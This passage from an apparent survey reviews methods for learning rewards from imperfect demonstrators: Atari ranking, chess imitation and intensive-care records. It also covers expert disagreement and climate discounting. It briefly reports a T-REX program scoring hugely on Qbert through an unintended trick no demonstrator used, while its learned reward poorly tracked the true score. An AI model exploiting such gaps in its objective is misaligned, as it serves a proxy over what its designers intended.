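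These conditions were favourable because the learner was given the form of the reward function and had to find only one number. The more accurate models also came from flights towards pads whose positions the experimenters knew. In other fields, researchers could measure people's errors on problems with known answers and assume that people make the same errors elsewhere. A doctor who underestimates treatment success rates for common diseases, where large trials have measured them, may do the same for a rare disease. But her treatment records for the rare disease can't confirm this, because they don't separate her beliefs from her values.

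### Demonstrators who are still learning

The simulated pilots who had stopped training early were unskilled, but their policies did not change while the learner watched. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) studied simulated demonstrators who improve as they go. These demonstrators begin with no idea which actions are good. After each attempt, they revise their estimates of how good the actions are and become more likely to choose those that now look better.

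The test used a grid of 5 by 5 squares with one hole and two places that gave rewards. Each reward could take one of five values, so there were 25 possible combinations and a blind guess had a 4 per cent chance of being right. Giles and Chan ran each version 150 times. When the demonstrator was learning but the learner assumed that the demonstrator's policy was fixed, the learner gave the true combination a probability barely above 4 per cent, even after 181 attempts. It did about as badly when the demonstrator's policy was fixed but it assumed that the demonstrator was learning.

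This result is compatible with those in Lunar Lander, though it looks much worse. A demonstrator who starts with no knowledge behaves very differently from a noisily rational one, and Hong and colleagues guarantee small errors only when such differences are small. Giles and Chan found that inference was worst for the earliest attempts and improved as the demonstrator's behaviour stabilised. They take this as support for the common approach of letting people practise before recording them.

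An approximate model of the demonstrator's learning was enough to do better. Giles and Chan varied, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the demonstrator's estimates depended on everything that followed an action rather than on its immediate result and an estimate of what would come next. When the true setting was 0.5 and the learner assumed any value from 0 to 0.8, it gave the true combination a probability of at least 20 per cent. Twenty per cent is five times what guessing would give, though it can leave most of the probability on wrong combinations.

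If the learner has the right model, a demonstrator who is still learning can reveal more than an experienced one. For example, two buttons might each give an apple or a banana with equal probability. A person who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. A person who doesn't may press the same button again after getting an apple and switch after getting a banana, which suggests she prefers apples. In the grid, demonstrators who were learning were more informative than fixed ones when both made many random errors, and less informative when both made few.

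This could help when the best behaviour is unknown, because people can react to good or bad results without knowing what it is. But they have to see the results and adjust what they do in response. A doctor who sees her patients a week later can do this, but a minister whose pension reform takes thirty years to have its full effect mostly can't. The learner also needs a roughly correct account of how people learn, and Giles and Chan tested their account only on simulated demonstrators.

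### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Researchers often have demonstrations from several people of unknown and unequal skill. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) presents IRLEED, a method that tries to estimate each person's skill. It assumes that demonstrator i is noisily rational, with a personal rationality constant βᵢ, and pursues the true reward r plus a personal deviation εᵢ. A large deviation means the demonstrator aims at the wrong thing, and a low βᵢ means they act erratically. IRLEED estimates the shared reward together with each demonstrator's βᵢ and εᵢ, and gives erratic demonstrators less influence on the shared reward.

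In one test, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators who each made 40 trips through a grid. They tried 121 combinations of the two kinds of error, repeating each one 100 times. On average, IRLEED's policy did 30.3 per cent better than that of a standard IRL algorithm that treated all the trips as a single expert's. In one case they illustrate, the demonstrators went too often to one corner of the grid. The standard algorithm treated this bias as something the demonstrators valued, while IRLEED removed it.

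IRLEED sometimes also did better than every demonstrator. On Lunar Lander with three simulated pilots who had both kinds of error, a version that learned only from recordings scored about 229 points, 1.34 times as much as the best pilot. A standard IRL method scored 0.81 times as much as that pilot, and an earlier method that models only how erratic each person is scored 0.84 times as much. IRLEED still scored less than the best pilot in a set without added errors, who scored 277. When the recordings contained no added errors, IRLEED gave no advantage.

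Beliaev and Pedarsani also added recordings of people playing two Atari games to recordings from a trained program. With both sets, IRLEED scored 910 on Space Invaders and 9,336 on Qbert, up from 768 and 8,049 with the program's recordings alone. The standard method gained almost nothing from the human recordings. This is only weak evidence about human mistakes, because the human recordings also differed in colour and frame rate. Every method did badly when it learned from the human recordings alone, which Beliaev and Pedarsani attribute to this mismatch.

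The gains in the grid depend on the experimenters having drawn each demonstrator's errors independently from a distribution centred on zero, so that the errors tended to cancel. If all five demonstrators had overvalued the same corner by the same amount, nothing in their behaviour would have distinguished this mistake from the true reward.

Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is not the only solution. Suppose one doctor behaves as if a treatment's side effects do 3 points of harm, and another as if they do 5. The true figure could be 4, with errors of −1 and 1, or 7, with errors of −4 and −2. The practical version of IRLEED penalises large errors, which favours 4. This is sensible if the doctors' mistakes scatter around the truth. If they disagree because they value their patients' comfort differently, the method still returns a figure between theirs and records each doctor's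 difference from it as error.

### Ranking the demonstrations

Another way to improve on poor demonstrators is to say which of their attempts were better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, did this with a method called T-REX. It takes a set of recordings ranked from worst to best and trains a neural network to give each moment a reward. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the total rewards for two recordings, the network treats the probability that j is better as

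exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)).

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the ranking. A second program then learns to collect as much of the reward as possible.

Standard IRL finds a reward function that makes the recorded behaviour look good, whereas T-REX finds one that explains why some recordings are better than others. In Breakout, where the player destroys bricks with a ball, the network gave its highest reward to a screen with many bricks gone. A program maximising this reward can earn more of it by destroying more bricks than any demonstrator did.

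Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 recordings per game from programs at different stages of training. They ranked the recordings by true score but hid the on-screen score so that the network couldn't read it. They also tried rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Six workers compared each pair of videos, and the researchers used the majority judgement.

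| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Of two methods that imitate the demonstrators, one did worse than the average demonstration in every game and the other beat it in only one. The workers' majority judgements were right for 59 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game. With these judgements, T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games, but it failed completely in Enduro, where the judgements were least accurate.

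T-REX also worked with some recordings of human beginners, which Brown and colleagues ranked by true score. It scored 6,869 on Qbert, compared with 875 for the best person, and 20,000 on Video Pinball, compared with 4,210. But it scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best person scored 2,600, and fell well short of the best person on Ms Pacman. Both games require a player to navigate a maze and balance several aims.

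These scores make T-REX look somewhat more reliable than it is. Each is the best result from three training runs, and the experimenters needed the true score to know which run was best. On Qbert, the program got its huge score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstrator had used. The learned reward was a poor guide to the true score in that game, so the program may have found the trick partly by luck.

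Extrapolation can also fail badly. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to run as far as possible. The best demonstration covered 54.6 units, while T-REX covered 7.3. Medical records could produce a similar failure. If patients on 20 milligrams of a drug did better than patients on 10, and those on 30 did better still, a reward that rises with the dose fits the ranking perfectly. A planner might then prescribe 300 milligrams, though the records contain no evidence of the dose at which the drug becomes poisonous.

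People can often provide a ranking even when nobody knows the best policy. For example, most people can tell which of two beginners is better at Breakout even if they can't play it perfectly themselves. But they may not be able to rank two pension systems whose effects they haven't yet seen. When the best behaviour is disputed, different people give different rankings, and fitting one reward function to all of them again requires deciding how much weight to give each person. Kim and colleagues add that a ranking can't help when demonstrators are equally good overall but each is better at a different task.

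Researchers can rank demonstrations without asking anyone to judge them. Brown and colleagues recorded a program as it learned to control simulated robots, and assumed that later attempts were better than earlier ones. The results were mostly similar to those with the true ranking. This works for a program that improves with practice, but a profession can gradually adopt a worse treatment.

In 2020, Brown, Goo and Niekum published a successor, D-REX, which makes its own ranking. It trains a copy of the demonstrator, adds different amounts of random noise to the copy's actions, and assumes that more noise makes the result worse. This assumption is reasonable for a player who is better than chance, but it fails for some systematic mistakes. The doctor who wrongly believes that a treatment rarely works never gives it, although it would be worth 2 points per patient on average. If noise made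 her copy treat half the patients, the average result would improve by 1 point per patient. D-REX would still rank the noisy copy below the copy without noise, and would learn to score the treatment as harmful.

### Averaging out mistakes

A system that only imitates can sometimes do better than everyone it imitates. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on human chess games from Lichess. They trained one model only on games between players rated up to 1000, another on games up to 1300 and a third on games up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next move from the moves so far, without being given a board, the rules or any player's rating.

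The experimenters then changed the temperature, a setting that controls how the model chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts people would. Near 0, it almost always plays the move it assigns the highest probability. The experimenters rated each model from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. For the first model, that is about 500 points above the training limit, roughly the gap at which the stronger player scores 9 points out of 10.

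Suppose 40 per cent of players find the right move in some position, and the rest split equally between six bad ones. An exact copy of these players would find the right move 40 per cent of the time. A model that always picks the most popular move would always find it, because each bad move attracts only 10 per cent of players. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact copy of the pooled players can't do better on average than the best of them, while sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote.

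Voting can also combine different skills. If some players are good at openings and others at endgames, and each group plays at random elsewhere, the most popular move is right in both phases. In the experiment, lowering the temperature for the model trained on the weakest players raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position. Most of the improvement came from large gains in a few positions, as we would expect if the vote removes occasional blunders.

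The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. To test this, they measured how widely players' moves differed in positions that came up at least a hundred times. Moves varied most in games by players rated up to 1000 and least in games by players rated up to 1500. This fits their explanation, but there were only three models, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. Since all three models ended up near 1500, another possible explanation is that models this small can't play much better than that without being given the board position.

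Averaging helps only if people make different mistakes. In the earlier example, the treatment works for 60 per cent of patients and is worth giving whenever the rate is above 40 per cent. If doctors' estimates scatter around the true figure with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 84 per cent of doctors decide to treat, and a majority vote of 101 of them is almost always right. If they all trained on the same misleading study, so that their estimates scatter around 30 per cent instead, about 31 per cent still decide to treat, but the majority vote is almost always wrong.

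In general, if each person's estimate is the truth plus a shared error b and an independent error with standard deviation σ, the average of n estimates has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n.

Averaging over more doctors shrinks the effect of their individual errors towards zero but does not reduce the error they share. With a shared error of 30 points and individual errors of 20, the typical error is 36 points for one doctor and just over 30 for the average of a hundred.

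An experimenter can check whether people's errors cancel if the optimum is known. Otherwise, experts who agree may all be right or may all be making the same mistake. Disagreement doesn't show that their errors cancel either, because their estimates can vary widely around a wrong figure. Independent evidence would help, such as estimates from doctors who trained in different countries on different studies, but only to the extent that those studies don't share a flaw.

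Voting does not solve the problem when people disagree about values. In the hospital where half the doctors operated and half gave a drug, a few extra operations would make surgery the most common choice, and the low-temperature copy would then operate on everyone. It would never choose the combined treatment, which no doctor gave. Zhang and colleagues' results show only that a model can remove errors, and they say the results are not evidence that it can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

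### A known win condition

DeepMind's 2017 work on the board game Go showed how much predicting experts' moves differs from playing well. Its researchers trained one network on human games and another, AlphaGo Zero, entirely through games against itself. The first network was better at predicting professional players' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

Nobody knew the best way to play Go, but the rules determine who wins and a computer can easily play millions of games, so AlphaGo Zero didn't need demonstrations.

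Other fields rarely have both a win condition and a way to run millions of trials. A hospital can record whether a patient survived, which is something like a win condition, but it can't treat the same patient a million times to find out what works. A simulator of the illness would help only as far as it was accurate, and the decisions nobody has tried are the hardest to simulate accurately. When people disagree about values, they disagree about the win condition itself.

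### Language models

Language models usually have no score like the one in Breakout, so researchers rely on human or automated judges of their answers. Kim and colleagues point out that these models commonly learn from many imperfect human raters of differing quality. They tested their method on a grid and on fine-tuning a language model, and report that it did better than the methods they compared it with. The method also uses a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best policy. A company could set these limits for school maths problems by checking a sample of each person's answers, but for advice on whether to leave a marriage, it would first have to decide what the best advice was.

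Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use demonstrations without declared limits or a ranking. Their method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers, including its length, mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrators' answers from the model's own, and the reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. As the model trains on this reward, its answers change, so PARED retrains the classifier on the new ones.

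GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiment, answering some prompts as if for adults and others as if for children. The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original Qwen model on 400 new prompts for each audience, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement. It judged each pair in both orders, and the experimenters left out the pairs on which its verdict changed.

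| Training | Win rate with 4,000 demonstrations | Win rate with 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 82.0% | not reported |
| Imitation, then helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% | not reported |

DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Here the demonstration counted as the better answer and the model's own as the worse. PARED's lead over DPO was small, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped slightly. With 4,000 demonstrations, PARED alone did worse than imitation, but adding it to imitation helped for both audiences. In a repeat with another small model, Gemma 3 4B, imitation alone gave no gain, with a win rate of 50.1 per cent, and adding PARED raised the win rate to 61.8 per cent.

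Wiliński and colleagues describe the reward as coming from demonstrations alone, in the sense that nobody had to compare answers for this task. But the reward also depends on helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, which already contained some information about what a good answer looks like. The demonstrations did add something, because simply maximising the two scores after imitation lowered the win rate from 79.0 to 73.8 per cent. They seem to have shown which combination of features to aim for.

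The experiment doesn't test whether PARED can outperform its demonstrator, because it compared the trained model with the original Qwen model and not with GPT-5.1. The reward also favours answers that resemble the demonstrations, so if GPT-5.1 consistently makes a mistake, the classifier may treat it as a sign of a good answer. Gemini could detect such a mistake only if it didn't make the same one. No person wrote the demonstrations or judged the results, so the win rates measure how often Gemini chose the answers of a model trained to imitate GPT-5.1 over those of the original Qwen model.

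PARED can handle some differences in what people want. It trains a separate classifier for each audience, so the same feature can count differently for adults and for children, while a single model learns to answer both. This requires knowing which audience each demonstration was for, and it works only when each audience can have its own answer, as here.

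## Records of professional decisions in medicine and public policy

Hospital charts record what experienced clinicians did when their decisions had real consequences. Researchers who apply inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to medicine often use MIMIC, a public database of anonymised records from the intensive care units of one Boston hospital. It contains vital signs, laboratory results and treatments for tens of thousands of patients.

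Unlike most of the experimenters in the previous section, researchers using these records don't know the true reward function behind a doctor's choices, and they can see only how each patient did on the treatment she received. If a patient got fluid and died, they can't tell from her chart whether a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, would have saved her.

Both gaps matter in sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* points out that trials and observational studies have linked some treatment strategies to lower mortality, but that a doctor can't necessarily know at the time which decision is better.

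### Inferring what intensive care doctors want

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) studied when doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give. Taking a patient off the ventilator too late raises hospital costs, and doing so too early risks complications. The data came from 707 admissions in which patients received the sedative propofol. Every ten minutes, the learner chose whether the ventilator should be on or off and which of four levels of propofol to give.

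With guidance from doctors at another hospital, Yu and colleagues wrote seven components of the reward function, such as keeping vital signs within a safe range, and used IRL only to find their weights. They first tried Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, but it never settled on a policy. They blame this on features that depended on how long patients stayed, which in turn depended on things like bed shortages. A method that assumes noisy rationality did settle, and it gave the largest weights to time on the ventilator (0.28) and keeping vital signs in range (0.26). Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors give these a higher priority.

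They judged the resulting policy by how often it matched the doctors' actions in 141 admissions the learner had not seen. They compared it with policies for equal weights and three sets of random weights.

| Weights | Both actions match | Ventilator matches | Sedative matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 53.9% | 99.7% | 54.2% |
| Equal | 53.5% | 99.6% | 53.9% |
| Random, set 1 | 23.5% | 45.7% | 51.0% |
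| Random, set 2 | 14.1% | 35.5% | 39.1% |
| Random, set 3 | 17.2% | 34.9% | 54.1% |

The ventilator figure is less impressive than it looks. Every patient spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator, or 144 ten-minute steps, and doctors rarely switched it on or off. A rule that always left the ventilator as it was would therefore match the doctors' decisions almost every time.

The inferred weights also did barely better than equal ones, although they ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, while equal weights give each component about 0.14. The records therefore provide little evidence that doctors have the inferred priorities rather than equal ones. Planners using these two sets of weights could still act differently in a hospital with other patients or equipment.

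A policy can also match doctors' decisions without treating patients well. Yu and colleagues counted treatment as expert if the patient came off the ventilator successfully at the first attempt, and as non-expert if doctors had to put the patient back on it. The learned policy matched the sedative dose more often in the non-expert treatment (63.4 per cent of the time) than in the expert treatment (44.5 per cent).

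In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) tried to estimate whether a learned policy would save lives. They used records of 14,012 patients with sepsis, and their policies chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every hour. The reward depended on changes in indicators of a patient's condition, and they used IRL to adjust the weight of each indicator. Some indicators came from guidelines for diagnosing sepsis. They added two more, blood oxygen pressure and clotting time, because these were the most important for predicting death in a separate model.

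The results depended heavily on which indicators the reward included. When it included blood pressure and lactate (a sign that tissues are short of oxygen), the estimated mortality was 17.2 per cent, worse than the doctors' 14.5 per cent. Adding the two indicators from the separate model reduced the estimate to 11.3 per cent. Five other combinations gave estimates between 12.2 and 14.7 per cent. The researchers chose the combinations, and the doctors' behaviour affected only the weights within each one.

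### Learning from decisions that may be wrong

Yu and colleagues presumed that the recorded decisions were optimal. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption and tried to separate good decisions from bad ones. They used data on 12,305 sepsis patients from MIMIC and 1,601 people with type 2 diabetes from a hospital in Singapore.

The method begins with a rule, developed with clinicians, that marks some decisions as bad. The main rule for sepsis groups similar patients. After each decision, it counts how many of three things went wrong: a rise in a score for organ failure, a rise in lactate above a threshold, or a fall in blood pressure below a threshold. If the count is higher than the group's average, the rule marks the decision as bad.

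Perera and colleagues then train a bad policy to copy the bad decisions and a good policy to resemble the remaining decisions while avoiding the bad ones. A third policy, of middling quality, mixes the two equally. They apply all three to recorded patients and train a reward function to score the good policy's decisions highest and the bad policy's lowest. This resembles T-REX, which learned from ranked recordings of games, except that the ranking comes from a rule about patients' immediate progress. Finally, they use a planner to search for the policy that collects the most reward.

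For sepsis, the estimated mortality was 11.87 per cent, compared with 21.36 per cent under the doctors' treatment and 14.76 per cent under the best of the other methods. For diabetes, an estimated 58 per cent of patients would end treatment with high blood sugar, compared with 74 per cent under their doctors.

The rule can label a correct decision as bad when a patient is unlucky. Suppose every doctor gives the same correct treatment to a group of identical patients, and some deteriorate anyway. Their counts are above the group's average, so the rule marks the treatment as bad for them but not for the others. The rule also uses only outcomes one step later, which is four hours in the sepsis data, so a treatment that makes patients slightly worse for an evening and much better by the next day could count as a mistake.

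### Why old records are weak evidence that a policy beats doctors

Researchers made all of these estimates without treating any patients. Yu and Huang first used the records to estimate how much future reward follows each treatment in each kind of situation. They sorted the cases by this estimate and calculated the share of patients who had died at each level, which gave a curve relating estimated reward to mortality. They then estimated the new policy's average reward and read the matching mortality off the curve.

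Patients with a high expected reward were probably less ill to begin with, so the curve of mortality against expected reward partly shows that healthier people die less often. Using the curve to estimate a new policy's mortality assumes that raising the expected reward by changing treatment prevents as many deaths as the same increase due to milder illness.

Estimating the new policy's reward is difficult too, because the records come from different decisions. A standard technique, importance sampling, multiplies each patient's result by

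ω = product over the patient's decisions of π_new(a | s) / π_doctor(a | s).

This method gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have. A patient gets zero weight if the new policy would never have taken one of the recorded actions. Perera and colleagues tested their sepsis policy on roughly 3,100 patients with about 12 recorded decisions each. If doctors and the new policy agreed half the time, only one patient in 4,096 would have received the new policy's treatment throughout.

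Perera and colleagues therefore used a version that adjusts decision by decision, which can include the part of a patient's stay in which the two agree. They also report an effective sample size, which measures how much of the data is useful for the comparison. It was 860 for their best sepsis policy, out of a possible 37,915. So the estimate of 11.87 per cent depends on about 2 per cent of the recorded decisions, although its reported margin of error is only 0.01 percentage points.

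Collecting more records would not make up for facts that doctors saw but did not write down. Suppose half the patients in a unit look frail, but nobody records this. A drug reduces deaths among frail patients from 40 to 30 per cent, and doctors give it to all of them and only them. Of the other patients, 10 per cent die, so overall mortality is 20 per cent. In the records, 30 per cent of patients on the drug died, compared with only 10 per cent of those not on it. From these records, a policy of never giving the drug would appear to halve mortality to 10 per cent, but would actually raise it to 25 per cent.

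The same problem affects another check in the Smart Imitator study. For most groups of patients, mortality was lowest when the doctor's dose was close to the recommended one. This would happen if the recommended doses were best, but it could also happen if doctors depart from common doses when a patient is unusually ill in ways the chart doesn't capture, since such patients die more often whatever dose they receive. Perera and colleagues argue that their design reduces such biases, but the rule that marks bad decisions uses only recorded measurements, so it can't correct for unrecorded frailty.

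In the two sepsis studies, Yu and Huang's policies use about 35 per cent less vasopressor than the doctors did, while Perera and colleagues' policies use more. Both teams estimate that their best policy would prevent many deaths among patients at the same Boston hospital. Both could be right if their patients differed enough, but the estimates can't show this. Yu and Huang acknowledge that unrecorded factors can make such evaluations misleading, and Perera and colleagues call for prospective clinical trials. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the new policy or usual care would, on average, balance frailty between the groups, even if nobody measured it.

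### Apparent mistakes and missing observations

If the chart omits what a doctor saw, a good decision can look like a mistake. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors use treatment A for the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were wrong.

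Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors were close to optimal and ask how much information would have to be missing for this to be true. They first fit one reward function to all patients and freeze it. Then they give each patient n a set of personal adjustments to the rewards, zₙ, and look for the smallest ones that explain what the doctors did:

minimise Σ ‖zₙ‖, subject to (total mismatch between the doctors' actions and the best policy) ≤ ζ,

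where ζ is the mismatch they are willing to accept. In practice, they balance the two aims by penalising large adjustments. The result doesn't reveal what the missing information was, but its size suggests how much there might be.

In simulations, the average adjustment grew with the amount of hidden information, as it should. It was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined a traveller's route, 1.1 when the same fact governed two turnings, and 2.7 when two independent facts governed them. In a simulator of cancer treatment, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the experimenters hid more of the patient's condition from the learner.

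The next analysis used 1,684 real admissions of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Each hour, the doctors gave fluid, a vasopressor, both or neither. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) matched 63.2 per cent of these actions, and adding the personal adjustments raised this to 89.4 per cent. The average adjustment was 5.6 when the learner had all the recorded measurements and 13.7 when it had only the time.

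The better match is not strong evidence that the doctors were right, because each patient's adjustment has 120 numbers (30 for each of the four actions) and only about 60 hourly decisions to fit them to. The penalty keeps many of these numbers near zero, but the adjusted model still matched 90.2 per cent of actions when its only input was the time. The size of the adjustments is more informative, because it fell when the learner was given more of what the doctors saw.

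Even the size of the adjustments measures missing information only if the doctors were nearly optimal. A doctor who habitually gives too much fluid would also need an adjustment. So would a doctor who puts more weight on avoiding the side effects of vasopressors, because the adjustments change the rewards themselves.

Smart Imitator and the method of Benac and colleagues can therefore lead to opposite interpretations of the same event. If a patient deteriorates after an unusual dose, Smart Imitator may treat the dose as a bad decision, while the other method looks for a hidden reason for it. Both studies used the same version of MIMIC, and nothing in the chart shows which interpretation is correct, though asking the doctor why she chose the dose might.

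### How often experts agree

An expert's mistakes would be easier to identify if other experts usually agreed on the right answer. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often specialists agree when they judge the same work.

The largest of these studies, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), is an OpenAI benchmark that compares work by AI systems, such as a legal document or a slide deck, with work by experienced professionals. The tests covered 220 tasks from 44 occupations. For each comparison, three graders from the relevant occupation chose the work they preferred or called a tie, without knowing which was the AI system's. Agreement between graders averaged 70.8 per cent, with the same answer counted as full agreement and a tie against a preference counted as half.

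Graders who picked a side by tossing a coin would agree 50 per cent of the time. If they chose at random among the two sides and a tie, their score would be about 56 per cent. Measured from these two baselines, the experts were only 42 and 34 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, respectively. The chance level is higher when one side usually wins. If graders prefer the professional's work 80 per cent of the time, two who choose at random in that proportion will agree on 68 per cent of comparisons. This may partly explain why Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement for the weakest AI systems.

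Other studies correct for chance directly. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level that chance would produce. For *MedTutor* (2026), two radiologists rated teaching material from an AI system. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts graded 75 software skills for AI agents that do medical research. For *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), specialists judged whether answers stated particular claims. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) had two experts classify information sources using written standards that other people had developed.

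| Study | What the experts judged | Agreement (0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|
| *MedTutor* | Textbook summaries | 0.66 |
| *MedTutor* | Relevance of research papers | 0.49 |
| *MedTutor* | Quality of multiple-choice questions | 0.05 |
| *MedSkillAudit* | Grade for each skill | 0.27 (weighted kappa, a similar measure) |
| *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* | Whether an answer states a claim, all topics | 0.53 |
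| *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* | Type of source | 0.83 |
| *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* | Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 |

The two experts in MedSkillAudit gave the same grade to only 28 of the 75 skills. In the Redpine evaluation, agreement ranged from 0.75 on sepsis to 0.20 on immunology, though the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims. Most of these panels were so small that one unusual expert could change the result a lot.

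Differences in values probably explain little of the disagreement about whether a text states a claim. Misreading and unclear criteria are more plausible causes. The experts who agreed most had detailed written standards, and the MedTutor paper suggests that its raters needed clearer guidelines for judging multiple-choice questions. Better instructions can't settle every dispute, though, and they may produce agreement by telling experts whose standard to use.

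Disagreement among physicians in HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how AI systems answer health questions, is harder to explain. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes 81.8 per cent of the variation in disagreement to the individual case. Uncertainty that more information could remove doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, which suggests that missing information was one cause. But each identified cause explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. The study found no clear effect of the medical field or the physician, so the main cause is probably not that some physicians are stricter than others in general. Values could still matter in particular cases, as could mistakes.

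Experts can also disagree systematically without disagreeing about values. When experts scored business ideas for *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), their agreement on exact scores was often close to zero, but they agreed more about which ideas were above average, so some of them were probably using the scale differently. The researchers conclude that the disagreement was not just noise and that pooled scores should not be treated as a stable truth.

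Doctors also disagree about what to do. In *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis*, clinicians read the same written cases, so they all had the same information about each patient. They still fell into three groups. One started fluids and vasopressors early, one kept treatment light throughout, and one escalated quickly. Their demographics, professional backgrounds and psychological traits did not explain the differences. The groups could reflect different beliefs about what works, different habits or different priorities.

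Decisions about ending life support depend more obviously on values. The study *Impact of advance directives on the variability between intensivists* asked intensive care doctors whether they would forgo life-sustaining treatment, first without and then with the patients' written wishes. Reading the wishes made the doctors more willing to forgo treatment but did not increase their agreement, which was 0.42 without the wishes and 0.28 with them, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the doctors disagreed mainly for reasons other than not knowing what patients wanted. They may have interpreted the wishes differently or given them different weight.

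Asking doctors for predictions as well as decisions would help separate these causes. If two doctors expect the same outcomes from each treatment but choose differently, they probably value the outcomes differently. *The Perceived Likelihood of Outcome of Critical Care Patients* collected predictions and decisions from intensive care doctors and general internists. The two groups made similar predictions on average, but individuals within each group varied widely. The researchers suggest that personal values and past experience may be responsible. Past experience can change what a doctor expects to happen, so the variation can't be attributed to values alone. Giving doctors the same case again a few weeks later would show how much of the variation is inconsistency.

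### Climate policy

Public policy has no equivalent of a database of thousands of similar patients. In climate policy, for example, there is only one atmosphere, and no large industrial economy has yet eliminated its net emissions. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that a minister who chose a policy in the 1990s has still not seen most of its effects. We therefore can't learn much from how governments reacted to the results of their own climate policies.

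Governments also respond to each other. Suppose a country loses 3 points by cutting its emissions, and the cut saves it and its neighbour 2 points each in avoided damage. A country that cuts alone loses 1 point, so neither cuts, although each would gain 1 point if both did. A learner that treated the two governments as a single decision-maker would infer that the damage avoided by each cut is worth less than 3 points to the two countries together, when it is worth 4.

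Even a correct account of what past governments wanted might not be a good guide to what policy should aim for. A policy may reflect an upcoming election, industry pressure or a compromise between parties, and people who disagree about climate policy would not accept any of these as its goal.

Researchers therefore usually work in the opposite direction. They state an objective, build a simulation of the economy and the climate, and search for the policy that does best. The economist William Nordhaus's DICE model, for example, adds up people's welfare over time and finds the path of emission cuts that maximizes the total. This approach avoids having to infer the objective from past decisions. Because the objective is explicit, critics can also change it and run the model again.

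The modeller then has to choose the objective. One of the most disputed choices is how much less to count welfare simply because it comes later. Nordhaus used a rate of 1.5 per cent a year, while the British government's Stern Review of 2006 used 0.1 per cent. Welfare a century from now counts about 23 per cent as much as welfare today at Nordhaus's rate and about 90 per cent as much at Stern's, so Stern's rate justifies much larger emissions cuts now.

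Nordhaus partly defended his choice by appealing to behaviour. He argued that a model should be consistent with the returns people actually earn on their savings and investments. Stern argued on ethical grounds that being born later doesn't make a person matter less. But behaviour doesn't settle the rate even if we accept Nordhaus's argument. In the standard formula, the return on savings is

r = δ + ηg,

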